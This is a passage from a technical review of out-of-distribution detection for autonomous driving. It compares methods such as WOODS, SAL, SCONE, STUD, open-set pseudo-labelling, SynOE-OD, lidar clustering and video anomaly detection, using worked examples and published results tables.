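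Chance alone produces errors of this size. To estimate a_out with a standard error of 0.10, a developer would need about 1,200 independent wild frames at π = 0.1 and about 4.8 million at π = 0.001. Recording 4.8 million frames at ten per second takes 133 hours of driving, and the developer would need more than that because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and therefore not independent.

The same factor appears in the guarantee for WOODS, a method that Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, designed for neural networks. With n labelled images and m wild ones, the expected loss on OOD data is at most

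best achievable loss + c (εₙ + εₘ) / π

where c is a constant and εₙ and εₘ are the errors from having finite samples. If these errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, making novelty ten times rarer requires a hundred times as much data to keep the bound the same. This applies to the labelled images too, which are the expensive ones.

The bound is less informative for deep networks. Its error terms depend partly on how easily the network can fit random labels. Deep networks can often fit them perfectly, and then more data may not tighten the bound. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that their training restricts the network enough to avoid this, for instance by penalising large weights and starting from an already trained classifier.

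### WOODS

WOODS trains one network both to classify familiar images and to detect unfamiliar ones. It scores each image by its energy, E, which is high when the network's outputs for all classes are low. The network accepts an image as familiar if its energy is below zero. Training minimises the share of wild images that the network accepts, while rejecting at most a share α of the ID images and keeping the classification loss at or below τ.

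A count of accepted images is unsuitable for training because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the count unchanged. WOODS replaces the count with a smooth function:

1 / (1 + exp(wE))

The network learns w, which sets how steeply the function falls around zero. With w = 1, an image with an energy of −2 counts as 0.88 of an acceptance, and one with an energy of 2 counts as 0.12.

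Ordinary training minimises a single loss and has no way to enforce limits. WOODS therefore uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns each limit into an additional loss. If the network exceeds a limit by u, the additional loss is

λu + (β/2)u²

Suppose α is 0.05 and the network rejects 15% of the ID images, so u is 0.10. With λ = 1 and β = 10, the additional loss is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. After each pass through the data, the method raises λ if the network still exceeds the limit, and it also raises β if the excess is larger than a set tolerance. Once the network is well within the limit, the additional loss becomes constant, so it no longer affects training. Outlier exposure usually gives its second loss a fixed weight instead, which the developer has to choose beforehand.

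In the experiments, α was 0.05 and τ was twice the loss of the original classifier. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that training met the limit on ID images to within a tolerance of 0.05. Since this tolerance equals α, the network could reject up to about twice the intended share of ID images. The published error rates are unaffected because they use a new threshold that accepts exactly 95% of ID images.

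### SAL

SAL, short for "separate and learn", first decides which wild images are unfamiliar, which WOODS never does, and then trains a classifier on the result. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient of the classification loss to separate the images. The gradient lists how strongly the loss on an image responds to each of the network's weights, and it tends to be small for images that the network fits well.

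SAL trains a classifier on the labelled ID images and computes their average gradient. It then computes a gradient for each wild image, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtracts the ID average. The next step finds the direction v in which these differences are largest overall, known as the top singular vector. An image's filtering score is the squared length of its difference along v:

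τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)²

Here gᵢ is the gradient of image i and ḡ is the ID average. (This τᵢ is unrelated to the loss limit τ in WOODS.) Suppose the gradients of three wild frames differ from ḡ by (0.4, 0.3), (0.3, −0.4) and (4, 3). The direction v is (0.8, 0.6), and the scores are 0.25, 0 and 25, so the third frame stands out. SAL sets the threshold so that about 95% of the labelled ID images score below it, and treats wild images above it as candidate outliers. It then trains a binary classifier to separate the ID images from the candidates, and uses this classifier instead of the filtering score to classify new images.

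A single direction detects common kinds of novelty better than rare ones. If ten wild frames have the difference (4, 3) and one has (−3, 4), v remains (0.8, 0.6) and the last frame scores 0, although its difference is just as large. Du and colleagues tried averaging the scores from several directions, which slightly worsened the results. But all the unfamiliar images in that test came from one collection of textures, so the result is weak evidence about recordings that contain many kinds of novelty.

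The filter can also miss unfamiliar objects that the network classifies confidently, because it uses the network's own prediction as the label. The loss on an image is then −log p, where p is the confidence in the predicted class, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. A deer that the network labels as a pedestrian with 99.9% confidence could therefore pass through the filter as familiar.

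### The conditions of SAL's guarantee

Du and colleagues prove that the filter makes few errors if the loss changes smoothly with the weights, some classifier fits the familiar data almost perfectly, and there are enough labelled and wild images relative to the number of weights. The network in their experiments probably had far more weights than its 25,000 labelled images, so the theorem may not strictly apply to it.

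The remaining condition concerns ζ, a lower limit on the gap between the average gradients of wild and ID data. The main error term for missed outliers disappears if

ζ ≥ 2.011 √(8β₁R) + 1.011 √π

where R is the lowest achievable loss on familiar data and β₁ measures the smoothness of the loss. Du and colleagues take R to be nearly zero, which leaves only the second term. With textures as the unfamiliar images and π = 0.5, they measured a gap of 2.49, well above the required 0.71.

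This condition is harder to meet when novel scenes are rare. The familiar part of the wild data has the same average gradient as the ID data, so the gap between wild and ID data is only π times the gap between OOD and ID data. If R is zero, the gap between OOD and ID data must be at least 1.011/√π, which is 3.2 at π = 0.1 and 32 at π = 0.001. The filter could still work with a smaller gap, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the main error disappears.

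The share of real outliers among the candidates also falls as π, the fraction of wild images that are unfamiliar, gets smaller. With textures in the wild data and π = 0.1, the filter missed 30% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly selected 3.7% of the familiar ones. Out of 1,000 wild images, it would select about 70 unfamiliar and 33 familiar ones. If the error rates were the same at π = 0.001, it would select about 70 unfamiliar and nearly 3,700 familiar images out of 100,000, so less than 2% of the selected images would be real outliers.

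SAL tolerated a milder version of this problem. At π = 0.05, nearly half of its candidates were familiar, yet its final error was almost the same as at π = 0.5. Du and colleagues did not test values below 0.05.

### Results when the novelty stays the same

One of the familiar datasets for both methods is CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Half of its 50,000 training images were used as labelled data and the other half went into the wild mixture. The unfamiliar images came from one of five other collections, which show house numbers, textures or places. In the main test, π was 0.1, and the wild data and the test contained different OOD images from the same collection. FPR95 treats ID as the positive class throughout, so it is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses.

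SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for a WOODS variant that adds a small separate network for detection and 11.53% for the energy-based version described above. Outlier exposure had an average of 18.89% when it treated all the wild images as outliers, and the best average among ten methods that used no wild data was 42.81%.

Wild data clearly helped in this test, but SAL and WOODS were almost equally good on three of the five collections. Most of SAL's lead came from photographs of places, where it missed 3.5% and WOODS missed 29.6% of them.

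SAL needed both of its steps. Compared with the full method, the average FPR95 rose to 33.58% when Du and colleagues used the filtering score directly on test images without training the binary classifier, and to 23.84% when they replaced their filtering score with GradNorm, a simpler measure of gradient size.

### Results when the novelty changes

A detector trained on unlabelled house numbers has an advantage when the unfamiliar test images are also house numbers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested WOODS with wild data whose OOD images came from a different source, a varied collection called 300K Random Images. The table compares FPR95 in the two settings, with π = 0.1 in both. The last column shows results for a method that uses no wild data and measures how far an image's features lie from those of the familiar classes.

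| Test images | WOODS, same collection in wild data | WOODS, different collection | Mahalanobis distance, no wild data |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.5% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN-R) | 0.4% | 59.3% | 21.2% |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 0.9% | 15.0% | 91.2% |
| Textures | 17.9% | 61.4% | 39.4% |
| Places (Places365) | 37.9% | 64.2% | 88.8% |
| Average | 11.5% | 54.3% | 59.6% |

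With a different collection in the wild data, WOODS missed more than half of the unfamiliar images on average. It still did better than the plain energy score without wild data, which missed 72.1%, so some of what it learned carried over. But the Mahalanobis method did better than WOODS on three of the five collections without any wild data. (Its classifier had the advantage of training on all 50,000 labelled images.)

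Drawing the wild and test outliers from the same source doesn't guarantee a low error either. When both came from 300K Random Images, WOODS missed 55.5% of the test outliers. House numbers are easier to learn as a group than random photographs because they look more alike. Unfamiliar objects on a road are probably more like the random photographs.

On the same collection, as π, the unfamiliar share of the wild data, fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the FPR95 of WOODS rose from 45.0% to 62.5% and that of outlier exposure from 53.7% to 75.3%. At π = 1, WOODS had no advantage over outlier exposure, because its benefit comes from handling the familiar images in the mixture.

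These tests may understate the problem of rarity. Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied π by changing how often they drew unfamiliar images for each training batch, but they kept the pool of such images the same size. Recordings from a road where novelty is rare would contain fewer distinct unfamiliar objects as well as a smaller proportion of them.

SAL also did worse when the unfamiliar images in the wild data came from a different collection than those in the test. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its average FPR95 was 0.7% when the collections matched and 7.5% when the wild data contained 300K Random Images instead. WOODS had an FPR95 of 9.6% with 300K Random Images.

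In a harder test with CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues used a cropped and a resized version of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They put one version in the wild data and tested on the other. SAL missed 43% of the resized images and 19% of the cropped ones. Since both versions come from the same collection, much of this error probably came from the cropping and resizing rather than from what the images showed.

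Another test avoided such differences by treating half of the CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar. SAL missed 29.7% of the unfamiliar images and WOODS missed 41.3%, even though the same unfamiliar classes appeared in the wild data. This test resembles driving more closely than the main test, because a new object on the road is recorded by the same camera as everything else.

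### Fog and darkness in the wild data

Recordings from real cars contain a third kind of material, namely familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, illustrate this with a classifier trained on cars in sunshine that later encounters cars in snow and a deer. It should still recognise the car in the snow but reject the deer. They extend the mixture accordingly:

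P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of inputs with covariate shift and π_s is the share with semantic shift. For most fleets, π_c is probably much larger than π_s, because fog and darkness are more common than unfamiliar types of objects.

WOODS handles this mixture badly because it trains the network to reject as much wild data as possible. This raises the energy of both a deer and a car in snow, which lowers the snowy car's score for "car". Bai and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a wild mixture of 50% noisy CIFAR-10 images, 10% house numbers and 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A classifier trained without the wild data identified 75.1% of noisy images correctly, compared with 52.8% after WOODS training. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 95%.

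The SCONE method requires ID images to have an energy below a negative margin η, not just below zero. This forces the network to give familiar images much stronger support. Similar images, such as noisy versions of the same objects, tend to receive more support too and end up on the familiar side of the boundary.

For a classifier with two classes, Bai and colleagues prove that this works if

η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

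where δ is the largest distance in feature space between a shifted image and its nearest familiar image of the same class, and L limits how quickly the classifier's output can change over that distance. With L = 4 and δ = 2, the margin must be below −4.7. With δ = 5, it must be below −10.7. A light mist might move a car only slightly in feature space, while darkness could move it much further and require a larger margin.

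SCONE improves recognition of known objects but detects fewer new ones. In the experiment with noisy images, a margin of −10 raised accuracy on those images from 52.8% to 84.7%, but the share of house numbers that the detector missed also rose, from 2.1% to 10.9%. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, accuracy on noisy images rose from 44.5% to 65.3%, while the share of unfamiliar images missed rose from 10.5% to 27.1%.

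A developer can choose the margin without labels by checking what share of the wild images the detector flags. With no margin, it flagged 58% of them, close to the 60% that had either kind of shift. With a margin of −10, it flagged 17%, which suggests that it had stopped flagging most of the noisy images. Bai and colleagues select the margin at which this drop occurs.

They also tested other simulated conditions, again with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The table gives accuracy on the shifted images, followed by FPR95 for the house numbers.

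| Condition | WOODS | SCONE |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 94.7% / 1.1% | 94.7% / 1.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% / 1.2% | 94.9% / 1.4% |
| Snow | 88.1% / 2.4% | 90.9% / 13.2% |
| Frost | 87.3% / 2.4% | 91.9% / 10.1% |
| Motion blur | 82.5% / 0.5% | 92.0% / 9.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 52.8% / 2.1% | 84.7% / 10.9% |

SCONE made no difference to accuracy in fog because WOODS already classified foggy images almost as well as clear ones. The simulated fog may have been too light to cause a problem. In snow, SCONE gained less than three percentage points of accuracy and missed over five times as many house numbers as WOODS. The benefit was much larger for noise and motion blur. Night images often contain both because cameras receive less light, so SCONE may be more useful at night than in fog. Bai and colleagues did not test night images, which can also contain headlights and deep shadows that noise and blur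 do not reproduce.

SCONE's detector should accept a foggy street as long as the objects in it are familiar. This suits a system that needs to find unknown objects without raising an alarm whenever there is fog, but not one that needs to warn when driving conditions differ from those in the training data, as the whole-scene monitors of Keser and colleagues do. A vehicle that needs both warnings would need a separate check for unfamiliar conditions.

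### From photographs to recorded drives

All these experiments classify photographs by their main subject, so success on them does not show that the methods would find a small pallet in a street scene. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) also tests SAL on CIFAR, but uses driving images from BDD100K in its work on VOS, a different method that generates artificial outliers.

The derivation also assumes that the familiar part of the wild data has exactly the same distribution as the labelled data. This held in the CIFAR experiments because both halves came from the same collection, but it may not hold for recorded drives. A fleet's recordings may come from different cameras, cities or seasons than the labelled images. A detector could then reject most of the wild data by recognising the different camera and still do well on its training objective.

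The acceptance formula offers a partial check on what the detector has learned. Since a_out can't be negative, π must be at least 1 − a_wild/a_in. If a detector accepts 95% of ID data but only 40% of wild data, at least 58% of the wild data must differ from the ID data in some way. A developer who expects one unfamiliar frame in a thousand would know that the detector had learned something other than unfamiliarity. The check would miss smaller differences, though, and a difference affecting only 1% of frames would still affect ten times as many frames as the real novelty.

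Developers could raise π, the share of unfamiliar frames, by keeping only the frames that a simpler detector flags as likely to be unfamiliar. If the flagged frames were 1% of the total and included half of the unfamiliar ones, π would rise from 0.001 to 0.05, the lowest value in the published tests. The familiar frames among them would be unusual, such as those with a low sun, so developers would have to select the labelled frames in the same way to keep the two sets comparable.

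Tuning is another practical problem. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose their training settings using images known to be unfamiliar, which a developer with only unlabelled recordings would not have. They also describe comparing settings by how much held-out wild data each detector accepts at a fixed ID acceptance rate. This method needs no OOD labels, but the same division by π makes it unreliable when unfamiliar scenes are rare.

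Wild data are most promising for unfamiliar things that recur. If a new type of delivery robot starts using a city's streets, recordings from one month can help a detector recognise it the next, much as in the tests with matching collections. A mattress falling from a van is a one-off event, more like the tests with different collections, where the benefit was much smaller. The robot and the mattress are both objects within a frame, so a detector also has to decide which parts of a recording to compare. STUD, the method from *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, takes its examples of the unknown from individual objects in unlabelled driving videos.

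## How do detectors learn about unknown objects from unlabelled driving footage?

Object detectors can learn about unknown objects by treating unlabelled things in driving footage, such as billboards and traffic cones, as examples of them. Spatial-Temporal Unknown Distillation (STUD) builds such examples from neighbouring video frames and trains the detector to be less certain about them. Unlabelled footage can also do harm, because a detector that labels its own training images may mistake an unknown object for a known one and then learn from the mistake.

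### One unknown object in a familiar frame

A frame can be familiar as a whole and still contain an unknown object, because the object usually covers only a small part of it. Suppose a monitor describes each frame by the average of 200 image patches. A lost suitcase that fills two patches and shifts each by 10 units moves the average by at most 0.1, while light rain that shifts every patch by 0.5 in the same direction moves it by 0.5. Scoring each object separately avoids this problem because the suitcase's patches are no longer averaged with the rest of the street.

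It also makes unfamiliar examples much easier to find, because unfamiliar objects are common in wild data while unfamiliar frames are rare. BDD100K has labels for eight classes, including cars, pedestrians and bicycles, so a detector trained on it can treat every tree and street light as unknown. But these objects are common and mostly harmless, and learning from them may not prepare a detector to recognize a hazard such as a mattress in the car's lane.

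### How STUD builds an unknown object

Du and colleagues built STUD on Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage object detector. It first proposes boxes that might contain an object, then gives each box a class. For every known object in a frame, such as a car, STUD constructs one unknown counterpart from other frames of the same video.

STUD first picks three reference frames at random from within nine frames of the current one. The detector proposes boxes in each reference frame, and STUD ranks them by energy and keeps only those between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Low-energy boxes probably contain known objects, and many high-energy boxes show plain background that is too easy to tell apart from a car.

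STUD then measures how much each remaining box j differs from the car. A small network encodes the features of both, and the dissimilarity sⱼ is the squared distance between the two codes. The unknown counterpart is a weighted average of the boxes' original features hⱼ:

ô = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Suppose three boxes remain: another car with a dissimilarity of 0.5, a traffic cone with 2 and a billboard with 3. Their weights are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.69, so the result is mostly billboard with some cone. However, the formula does not exclude known classes. A pedestrian also looks very different from a car, and only the energy filter prevents it from becoming part of the "unknown".

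The last step trains the detector to separate known objects from these constructed ones. From an object's energy E, it computes the probability that the object is known:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(θE))

The network learns θ, which scales the energy. The loss is −log p for a known object and −log(1 − p) for a constructed unknown, where p is the estimated probability that the object is known. With θ = 1, an unknown with an energy of −4 has p = 0.98 and a loss of 4.0. If training raises its energy to 2, p falls to 0.12 and the loss to 0.13. STUD adds this loss to the usual detection loss with a weight of 0.05. When the detector is in use, p is the object's OOD score, and a low value means the object is unfamiliar.

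### Results on BDD100K

Du and colleagues trained on BDD100K and tested on 1,914 everyday photographs from COCO and 2,100 driving images from nuImages. They chose these unfamiliar images because the labelled objects in them fall outside the eight known classes. FPR95 treats in-distribution (ID) objects as the positive class, so it is the share of detections in unfamiliar images that are mistaken for known objects. The last column gives mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for how accurately the detector finds and classifies known objects.

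| Method | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, nuImages | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, nuImages | Known objects, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.11% | 93.98% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31.0 |
| Energy | 78.36% | 86.02% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 31.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.06% | 79.02% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 31.0 |
| CSI (trains on rotated copies) | 69.38% | 80.06% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 29.8 |
| STUD | 52.18% | 77.57% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 30.5 |

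On COCO, STUD's FPR95 was almost 11 percentage points lower than the Mahalanobis baseline's, but its mAP was half a point lower too. On nuImages, FPR95 fell by only 1.45 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.0 points between STUD's training runs, and more than three quarters of the unfamiliar detections were still classified as known. AUROC did improve on nuImages, so STUD ranked objects somewhat better overall, even though the error at FPR95's strict threshold hardly changed.

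The result was weaker on NuImages, which is closer to the intended use, than on COCO, possibly because a detector can recognise COCO photographs partly by their style. Style does not help when the unfamiliar object appears in an ordinary driving image.

STUD's lead on COCO also shrank when Du and colleagues replaced the detector's ResNet-50 with a RegNetX. STUD's FPR95 stayed at about 52.5%, while CSI improved to 53.0% and the Mahalanobis distance to 54.0%. On nuImages, another baseline, which uses correlations between features, had a much better FPR95 than STUD (63.6% compared with 79.8%) but a worse AUROC.

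### What the video contributes

Du and colleagues varied the energy filter while keeping everything else the same. The table gives FPR95, again with ID as the positive class.

| Boxes kept, from lowest to highest energy | COCO | nuImages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.2% | 83.5% |
| 0–20% | 61.4% | 82.3% |
| 20–40% | 57.7% | 82.1% |
| 40–60% | 52.2% | 77.6% |
| 60–80% | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| 80–100% | 65.9% | 88.5% |

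The middle band was clearly the best, which supports the idea that useful examples are neither obviously known nor obviously background. But Du and colleagues compared the bands on the same unfamiliar images they used in the main comparison. On nuImages, every other band and every other weight they tried for the new loss did worse than the Mahalanobis baseline. A developer without unfamiliar images to tune on might therefore see no gain on driving images.

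When STUD drew its reference frames from the whole video rather than a narrower range, AUROC on COCO fell from 0.857 to 0.804, slightly below CSI. Distant frames tend to show different scenes, and Du and colleagues suggest that the unknowns built from them are too easy. Using three reference frames instead of one raised AUROC by 0.052, but using more than three lowered it, perhaps because the extra frames mostly repeat the same objects.

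Another test replaced the video with random noise added to the features of known objects. With noise, the AUROC on COCO was 0.836, compared with 0.738 for the plain energy score, so about four fifths of STUD's improvement over that score didn't require video. On nuImages, noise produced only about half of the improvement, so real footage may help more where the unfamiliar objects appear in street scenes.

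Du and colleagues also tried giving the constructed unknowns their own class, but FPR95 on COCO rose to 84.3%, worse than with the plain energy score. Schmarje and colleagues later gave borrowed objects their own class in UNCOVER.

### When unknown objects receive known labels

Most semi-supervised object detection has a different aim, which is to detect known objects better with fewer labels. A teacher network, trained on a small labelled set, draws boxes in unlabelled images. Boxes above a confidence threshold become pseudo-labels, and a student network trains on altered versions of the same images with these labels. In many systems the teacher then moves a little towards the student after each step:

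teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · student

Teacher-student training works if the unlabelled images contain only known objects. If the teacher labels a deer as a pedestrian with enough confidence to pass the threshold, the student learns to classify deer as pedestrians. Training then moves the teacher's weights towards the student's, and the teacher mislabels more deer. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, call this semantic expansion. They found that the share of unknown objects given known labels grew during training.

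One approach uses an offline filter, a separate network that checks each pseudo-label before the student network trains on it. The filter is Meta's DINO encoder, fine-tuned on crops of the labelled objects. Because no unknown objects were available for training, patches of background served as an extra class. The filter discards a pseudo-label if the crop's features are too far from those of the known classes.

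Liu and colleagues tested it on COCO with 4,000 labelled images, treating 40 classes as known and the other 40 as unknown. The table gives mAP on the known classes.

| Unlabelled images | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 32,091 images with known objects only | 22.1 | 22.4 |
| 94,144, including images with both kinds | 20.0 | 23.6 |
| 113,266, including images with unknown objects only | 19.9 | 23.3 |

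Tripling the unlabelled data made the detector worse unless the pseudo-labels were filtered, in which case the extra images helped. Contaminated pseudo-labels were still better than none, since training on the labelled images alone gave an mAP of only about 16. Contamination did more damage when fewer classes were known. With 20 known classes, unfiltered pseudo-labels raised mAP from 16.9 to just 18.4, while filtered ones raised it to 23.4.

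The filter detected unknown objects with an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.787 for the best online alternative, which adds an OOD branch to the object detector. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to interference between object detection and OOD detection when they share a network, and they found that pseudo-labels made an online detector worse. But the offline filter is also a different kind of network with different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the tasks.

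The main limitation for a vehicle is that developers remove the filter after training, and the finished detector has no class or score for unknown objects. The filter also doesn't account for covariate shift, so it might discard correct labels for ordinary cars in night footage.

Liu and colleagues used no driving data, but *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) tests semi-supervised detection on driving datasets, where rare classes and labelling errors cause further trouble. It reports gains of up to 6% from balancing the classes and removing images with poor pseudo-labels. Newer systems take pseudo-labels from open-vocabulary detectors, which look for any object named in a text prompt. The method in *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) nearly matched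 fully labelled training on two collections of everyday photographs, using labels for 1% or 10% of the images. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) notes that such pseudo-labels can still include boxes around objects that don't exist.

### Learning from the unknown objects instead of discarding them

Allabadi, Lucic and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Open-World Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, keep the unknown objects and train the student to detect them as one additional class. Their OOD detector is a set of small autoencoders, one for each known class. Each compresses an object's 1,024 features to 64 and then reconstructs them. An object is assigned to a class if that class's autoencoder reconstructs its features with an error below a threshold, and counts as unknown if none does. Because each autoencoder is trained on only one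 class, objects from the other known classes can stand in for unknown objects when choosing the threshold.

The teacher labels the known objects as usual. CutLER, a separate model trained without labels to outline objects of any kind, proposes boxes for the unknown ones. Where a known and an unknown label overlap strongly, the method keeps only the unknown label. The student then trains from scratch on both sets of labels.

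Allabadi and colleagues tested this on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with 15 known and five unknown classes. The autoencoders wrongly flagged 14% of known objects and had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a single autoencoder shared by all classes. AUROC shouldn't depend on the threshold, but theirs ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 as the threshold changed, so they probably calculated it from yes-or-no decisions. If so, it is the average of the share of unknown objects caught and the share of known objects accepted, and 0.72 means the autoencoders caught about 58% of the unknown objects.

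Ordinary pseudo-labels produced almost all of the improvement on known classes, raising average precision from 61.3 to 64.3. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the object was at least half of their combined area. Adding the unknown class raised average precision on known classes to 64.4. The student scored 10.2 on unknown objects. When Allabadi and colleagues supplied perfect boxes for the unknown objects in the unlabelled images, that score rose to 36.8, so the main weakness was finding the objects. Besides missing objects, automatic boxes can lead the detector to treat a patch of grass or part of an object as a whole unknown object, according to *UADet* (2024).

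### Objects that never get a box

STUD has the same weakness. It can only score boxes the detector has already drawn, and ordinary training teaches a detector to ignore unlabelled objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark that, like the STUD tests, uses BDD100K as the familiar data and everyday photographs as the unfamiliar data. A plain Faster R-CNN drew no boxes in 45% of the photographs from COCO and 59% of those from Open Images. AUROC and FPR95 leave these images out, so a detector can score well while missing most unknown objects.

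Montoya and colleagues then found that detectors trained on BDD100K found and flagged about 3% of unknown objects when using scores based on the network's output, and about 9% when using scores based on its features. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would produce more boxes to score, but also more false alarms. Work on scoring boxes continues, for instance in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026).

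The strongest recent camera results come from training the detector to draw boxes around unknown objects. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to paint objects such as penguins into street scenes, then trains detectors to find them as an extra class. The paper compares this method, SynOE-OD, with VOS, which creates artificial unknowns from a detector's features and trains with the same kind of loss as STUD. The third detector in the table has only the usual classes, and all its detections count as unknown. Each cell gives the share of unknown objects found, followed by the number of false detections.

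| Test images | Known classes only | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% / 144 | 2.9% / 17 | 85.2% / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% / 6,772 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 57.3% / 1,222 |
| Lost and Found | 28.7% / 3,932 | 17.3% / 921 | 64.6% / 2,565 |

VOS found 16 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle, and SynOE-OD found 474. However, SynOE-OD also made about one false detection for every correct one on RoadObstacle, and about two for every correct one on Lost and Found, so its detections would need further checking before a car braked in response. Its mAP on known objects was 40.6, compared with 42.2 for the detector without an unknown class.

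Adding a class for unknown objects failed in STUD but worked in SynOE-OD, probably because SynOE-OD trains on visible objects with accurate boxes, while STUD's unknowns are blends of features with no location. In 1,307 places, however, SynOE-OD's generator had replaced a car with another car, so the "unknown" label was wrong. This error is the reverse of semantic expansion, because it puts known objects in the unknown class. Correcting these labels raised the average precision for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

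SynOE-OD also did better than open-vocabulary detectors that had no special training. On the OoDIS benchmark, which tests whether a detector locates each unknown object, its best versions scored 57.6 on RoadObstacle, 29.4 on RoadAnomaly and 39.2 on Fishyscapes, compared with 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7 for the open-vocabulary detectors. SynOE-OD did not need unlabelled footage to achieve this. A quarter of the painted images gave most of the benefit, which suggests that for finding obstacles, a modest number of well-placed boxes helps more than many unlabelled objects.

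### Lidar

Lidar offers another way to find objects without knowing their class. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes the ground from a scan, groups the remaining points into clusters and uses an energy score to decide which clusters are unknown. The system processed 76 scans a second on an older consumer graphics card. A mattress on the road would form a cluster even if the training data included no mattresses, as long as enough laser points hit it.

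Such systems have been hard to test because few real scans contain labelled unknown objects. Some researchers have inserted simulated objects into real scans, but a detector may recognise these by their unusual brightness or point density. Others have made artificial unknowns by resizing known objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses STU, a benchmark with labels for anomalous points. In example scenes, its method picked out armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats, while two older scoring methods also flagged ordinary tree trunks in forests.

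*Detecting What Matters* combines camera and lidar and doesn't distinguish known objects from unknown ones. It trains a detector on simulated drives to label each object harmful if it lies in a zone ahead of the car, and harmless otherwise. The zone's length is a minimum safe distance plus the distance the car travels in two seconds at its current speed, and the zone turns with the steering. The detector can label an animal harmful without recognising it as an animal, but an animal at the kerb counts as harmless until it steps into the zone.

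## How can a detector notice a novel scenario when every single frame looks familiar?

A detector can notice a novel scenario in familiar-looking frames by checking whether the scene changes over time the way scenes usually do. Most detectors of this kind train only on normal driving. They predict what will happen next and give a high OOD score when something else happens.

Suppose a car is travelling 20 metres behind another on an ordinary road, both at the same speed. The lead car suddenly brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the following car keeps its speed. One second later the gap is 16 metres. A car 16 metres ahead with its brake lights on is an everyday sight. Only the rate at which the gap closes is unusual, so a detector that scores each frame separately has no basis for flagging the scene.

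*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) stages a lead car braking hard in the driving simulator CARLA. The training data contain no hard braking by other cars, so this event is new to a model trained on them.

### How far ahead to predict

The width of the lead car in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the car is 90 pixels wide at 20 metres, it is 90.2 pixels wide a tenth of a second after the braking starts, 94.7 after half a second and 112.5 after a full second. A model that predicts a constant gap over the next tenth of a second is wrong by only 0.2 pixels when the braking starts, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. If the model predicts a full second ahead, its error is 22.5 pixels, but the detector has to wait a second to measure it.

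A more capable model extrapolates from recent motion. One second into the braking, it would predict that the car's width will grow from 112.5 to 117.6 pixels over the next tenth of a second. The true width is 118.7 pixels, so the error is only 1.1 pixels even though the braking is as hard as before. Improving the predictor can therefore make novel scenarios harder to detect, much as an autoencoder that reconstructs every image well cannot pick out an unfamiliar scene.

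### HF2-VAD on the braking scenarios

In *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024) adapted HF2-VAD, a method for fixed surveillance cameras, to a moving car. They trained it only on normal driving, using over 30,000 frames from four simulated cities, although the object detector that supplies the vehicles' bounding boxes learned from labelled images.

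The method cuts each vehicle out of the video and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels. It then computes the optical flow, which records how far each pixel moves between two frames. An autoencoder rebuilds this flow with the help of stored patterns of normal motion, so it should rebuild unusual motion badly. A second network predicts the vehicle's next image from its recent images and the rebuilt flow. The score combines the two errors:

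S = wᵣ (Sᵣ − μᵣ)/σᵣ + wₚ (Sₚ − μₚ)/σₚ

Here Sᵣ is the error in the flow and Sₚ is the error in the predicted image. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each error on normal training data are used to put the two errors on the same scale. The frame's score is the highest score of any vehicle in it.

The test had 13 scenarios in which the lead car braked at intervals along a route. Frames from the start of braking until the car stopped counted as anomalous. The table gives the AUROC for whole frames, first with boxes from the object detector and then with the true boxes from the simulator.

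| Conditions | Detected boxes | True boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| City, sunshine | 0.68 | 0.81 |
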